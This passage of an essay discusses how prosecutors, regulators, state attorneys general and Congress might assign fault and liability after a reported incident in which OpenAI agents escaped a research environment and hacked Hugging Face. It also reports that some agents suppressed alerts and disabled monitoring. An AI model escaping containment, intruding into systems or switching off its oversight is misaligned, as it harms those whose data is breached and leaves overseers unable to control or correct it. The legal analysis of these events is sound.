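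Prosecutors would have an easier case against a criminal who sent an agent to steal data, because the agent would be his tool and his own intention would be enough. The law is least suited to cases where the danger comes from what the agent does without instructions, and a safety regulator would worry about those cases most.

### What each response has to prove

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet in September. It also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, over safety concerns. A company can act on a suspicion in this way within hours, without proving anything or admitting fault, and it can reverse the decision just as easily.

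The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents from a company without showing that anyone broke the law. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents about security incidents and safeguards. If it later alleges an unfair practice, it will have to show that the practice is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that greater benefits do not outweigh. It will not have to show intent. A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded answers from OpenAI. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*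 describes the coalition's complaint as one about a failure to test and deploy the technology responsibly.

On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction that would, before any trial, stop OpenAI developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. Florida had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, mostly over harm to ChatGPT users. A federal judge returned the case to the state courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier argues that Florida need only show a substantial likelihood of winning, and does not have to prove separately that waiting would cause irreparable harm (WPTV, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

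If Uthmeier is right, the judge could halt OpenAI's development of models without deciding how dangerous the next one is. Florida sued under a law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, so much of the argument would concern what the company told its customers. Uthmeier also wants to stop ChatGPT from speaking in the first person, which would not prevent a break-in. Under a principle like least infringement, a court would have to match each restriction to the danger that justifies it. Uthmeier's best rhetorical point is that OpenAI's leaders have themselves called for restraint. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," his lawyers wrote. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The injunction was still a request in October, when Hindustan Times' *How Florida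 Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described Uthmeier's cases.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a California nonprofit, sued OpenAI the day after Florida filed its motion. It seeks a court order barring OpenAI's agents from other people's computers and requiring safer development. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) explains that LASST is suing under the state's unfair competition law, which lets a plaintiff sue a business for breaking another law. Here that law is California's anti-hacking statute, which prohibits intentional access without authorisation. So although LASST wants only to prevent future intrusions, it faces the same question about state of mind as a federal prosecutor. It answers by alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, as Atkins (2026) reports in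 *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

LASST must also show that it was harmed, because California does not let private plaintiffs enforce the unfair competition law merely in the public interest. LASST was not hacked, but it says it had to divert staff and money from other work to educate regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's highest court accepted a somewhat similar claim from a doctors' association in 2023, so the argument is not hopeless. Hugging Face could have shown harm much more easily, but it indicated that it would not sue. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

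On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, a condition that endangers a community or a considerable number of people. He does not have to show any harm to his own office. To prove the nuisance, California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A safety regulator would make a similar comparison. For unfair competition, the state can rely on misleading statements about safety without proving that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone.

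Yet Bonta does blame OpenAI. He calls the attack the predictable result of an internal culture that puts growth before safety, and accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Some of these accusations help to show that the danger will continue, but they also condemn the company, much as Feinberg thought punishment does. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court had ruled on the claims when Bonta filed them.

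Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change what prosecutors must prove. Under their AI Agent Accountability Act, as MeriTalk summarises it, someone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would be liable. This could be read to require that the agent itself be reckless, but Hawley has spoken of users who deploy agents recklessly, which would place the fault with the user. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards.

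"Had reason to know" is a much lower standard than knowledge. After the events of 2026, hardly any leading developer could deny having reason to know, so most trials would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Murphy says the heads of big AI companies could go to prison. Under this standard, carelessness could be enough to imprison them, as it can be for dangerous drivers in Canada. But a driver controls the car directly, while a chief executive may know little about how one of many tests was set up.

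The bill would also let the attorney general and the states sue to block companies, but only those that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. Officials using this power to stop a dangerous agent would first have to show fault, which the FAA did not have to do to ground the MAX. The senators announced the bill on 1 October, and it had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright described what would happen if it did. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

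### Who pays, who restarts, and what deters

Officials can stop a machine without finding fault, but afterwards they still have to settle matters such as who pays for the damage. According to Playtech's Romanian news report *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. Two companies can make such a bargain without deciding who was careless. A small business whose records an agent had destroyed would have much less to bargain with.

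If that business sued for negligence, it would have to find out what precautions the developer took, which would be expensive. Strict liability would spare victims this expense, and Ohm urged Congress to adopt it for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Congress could also borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, under which nuclear operators buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. But when several companies are involved, they will still argue among themselves about fault. Dickinson Wright notes that one provider's commercial terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A customer that had paid a victim would have a strong reason to show that the provider was careless and to ask a court to ignore those terms.

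Deciding who may restart a machine also raises the question. By its own account, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It had used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environment and had fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they said on 22 October that they had not verified the repairs.

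Eleven days may have been enough, but an outsider has little way to know, because the company that had lost control of its agents also decided when it had regained control. Boeing could not decide when the MAX was safe to fly again. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing certify new MAX aircraft as fit to fly, and gave back part of that job only in 2025. A regulator that depends on a company's information has to know whether the company has been honest, and that is partly a question of fault, even if the regulator does not want to punish anyone.

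California says that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Which of the two happened matters for a restart. If staff missed the signs, better monitoring might be enough. If managers saw the signs and carried on, new monitoring would not help much unless somebody outside the company could act on what it detected. The licensing agency in the earlier example faces a smaller version of this problem, because the man who hid his seizures might falsely report a year without one.

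Fault matters most directly for penalties. Florida's courts can forbid a deceptive practice without proof that it was wilful, but to impose a civil penalty they must find that the business knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. California allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and judges must consider how wilful the misconduct was, among other factors, when setting the amount. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for refusing a measure requested under Article 93, but only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

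This pattern has a practical reason. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley predicted at the hearing that companies would train agents more carefully if they knew they would be liable. He is probably right, but a company has more reason to take precautions if they count in its favour, as Dickson argued about pollution. Strict liability to victims can also encourage care, since a careful company causes fewer accidents and so pays for fewer. It works less well when the harm is more than the company could ever pay for.

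California's maximum penalty could be too small to matter to OpenAI. It would be $400,000 if a court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants. The state could count violations differently, such as one per misleading statement. It also wants the company to give up profits from unlawful practices, which would remove the gain whether or not anyone had meant to do wrong.

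### Whether blame makes companies keep quiet

At the same Senate hearing, Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked companies and the government to publish more about dangerous behaviour by agents and about how well safeguards work, while Hawley pressed for liability (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). These demands could conflict, because companies might disclose less if every disclosure could become evidence against them.

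California's suit shows that this worry is realistic. OpenAI reported in October that some agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It later published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta uses both disclosures in his case, along with the figure of more than 80 incidents, which the company gave his office. After reading the complaint, a lawyer at another laboratory might well advise against keeping a careful count of such incidents.

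But California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. It says the company answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, a promise not to blame anyone might have produced fuller answers, or it might have removed the state's means of demanding them. Even after Florida and LASST had filed the first lawsuits, OpenAI disclosed in late October a flaw its agents had found in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. That disclosure reflected well on its new defences, however, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do with worse news.

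Aviation uses both voluntary and mandatory reporting. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot files a report within ten days, the FAA will usually not fine him or suspend his licence. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, so someone may still have to decide whether he meant to break the rule. Airlines must notify the authorities of accidents.

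The criminal case against Boeing also complicates the claim that blame discourages disclosure. Prosecutors charged the company with deceiving the FAA about the software, not with designing it badly. A manufacturer that expects much harsher treatment for concealing a defect than for reporting it has good reason to report it. The case is weak support for this approach because it ended without a conviction, but the principle would suit AI developers. A law could require them to report serious incidents promptly to an investigator, bar the use of those reports to set penalties, and keep severe penalties for withholding or falsifying reports.

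The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials, began work in October and has 120 days to produce a report. It has told AI laboratories to disclose incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Companies would probably report more freely if they knew whether prosecutors could use what they disclosed.

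Protecting reports would also make it harder for victims to prove carelessness. A hospital that lost its records to an escaped agent might be unable to use the developer's account of the incident, and would have to find other evidence inside a company it had never dealt with. Strict liability would spare the hospital most of that search, because it would not have to prove the developer was careless.
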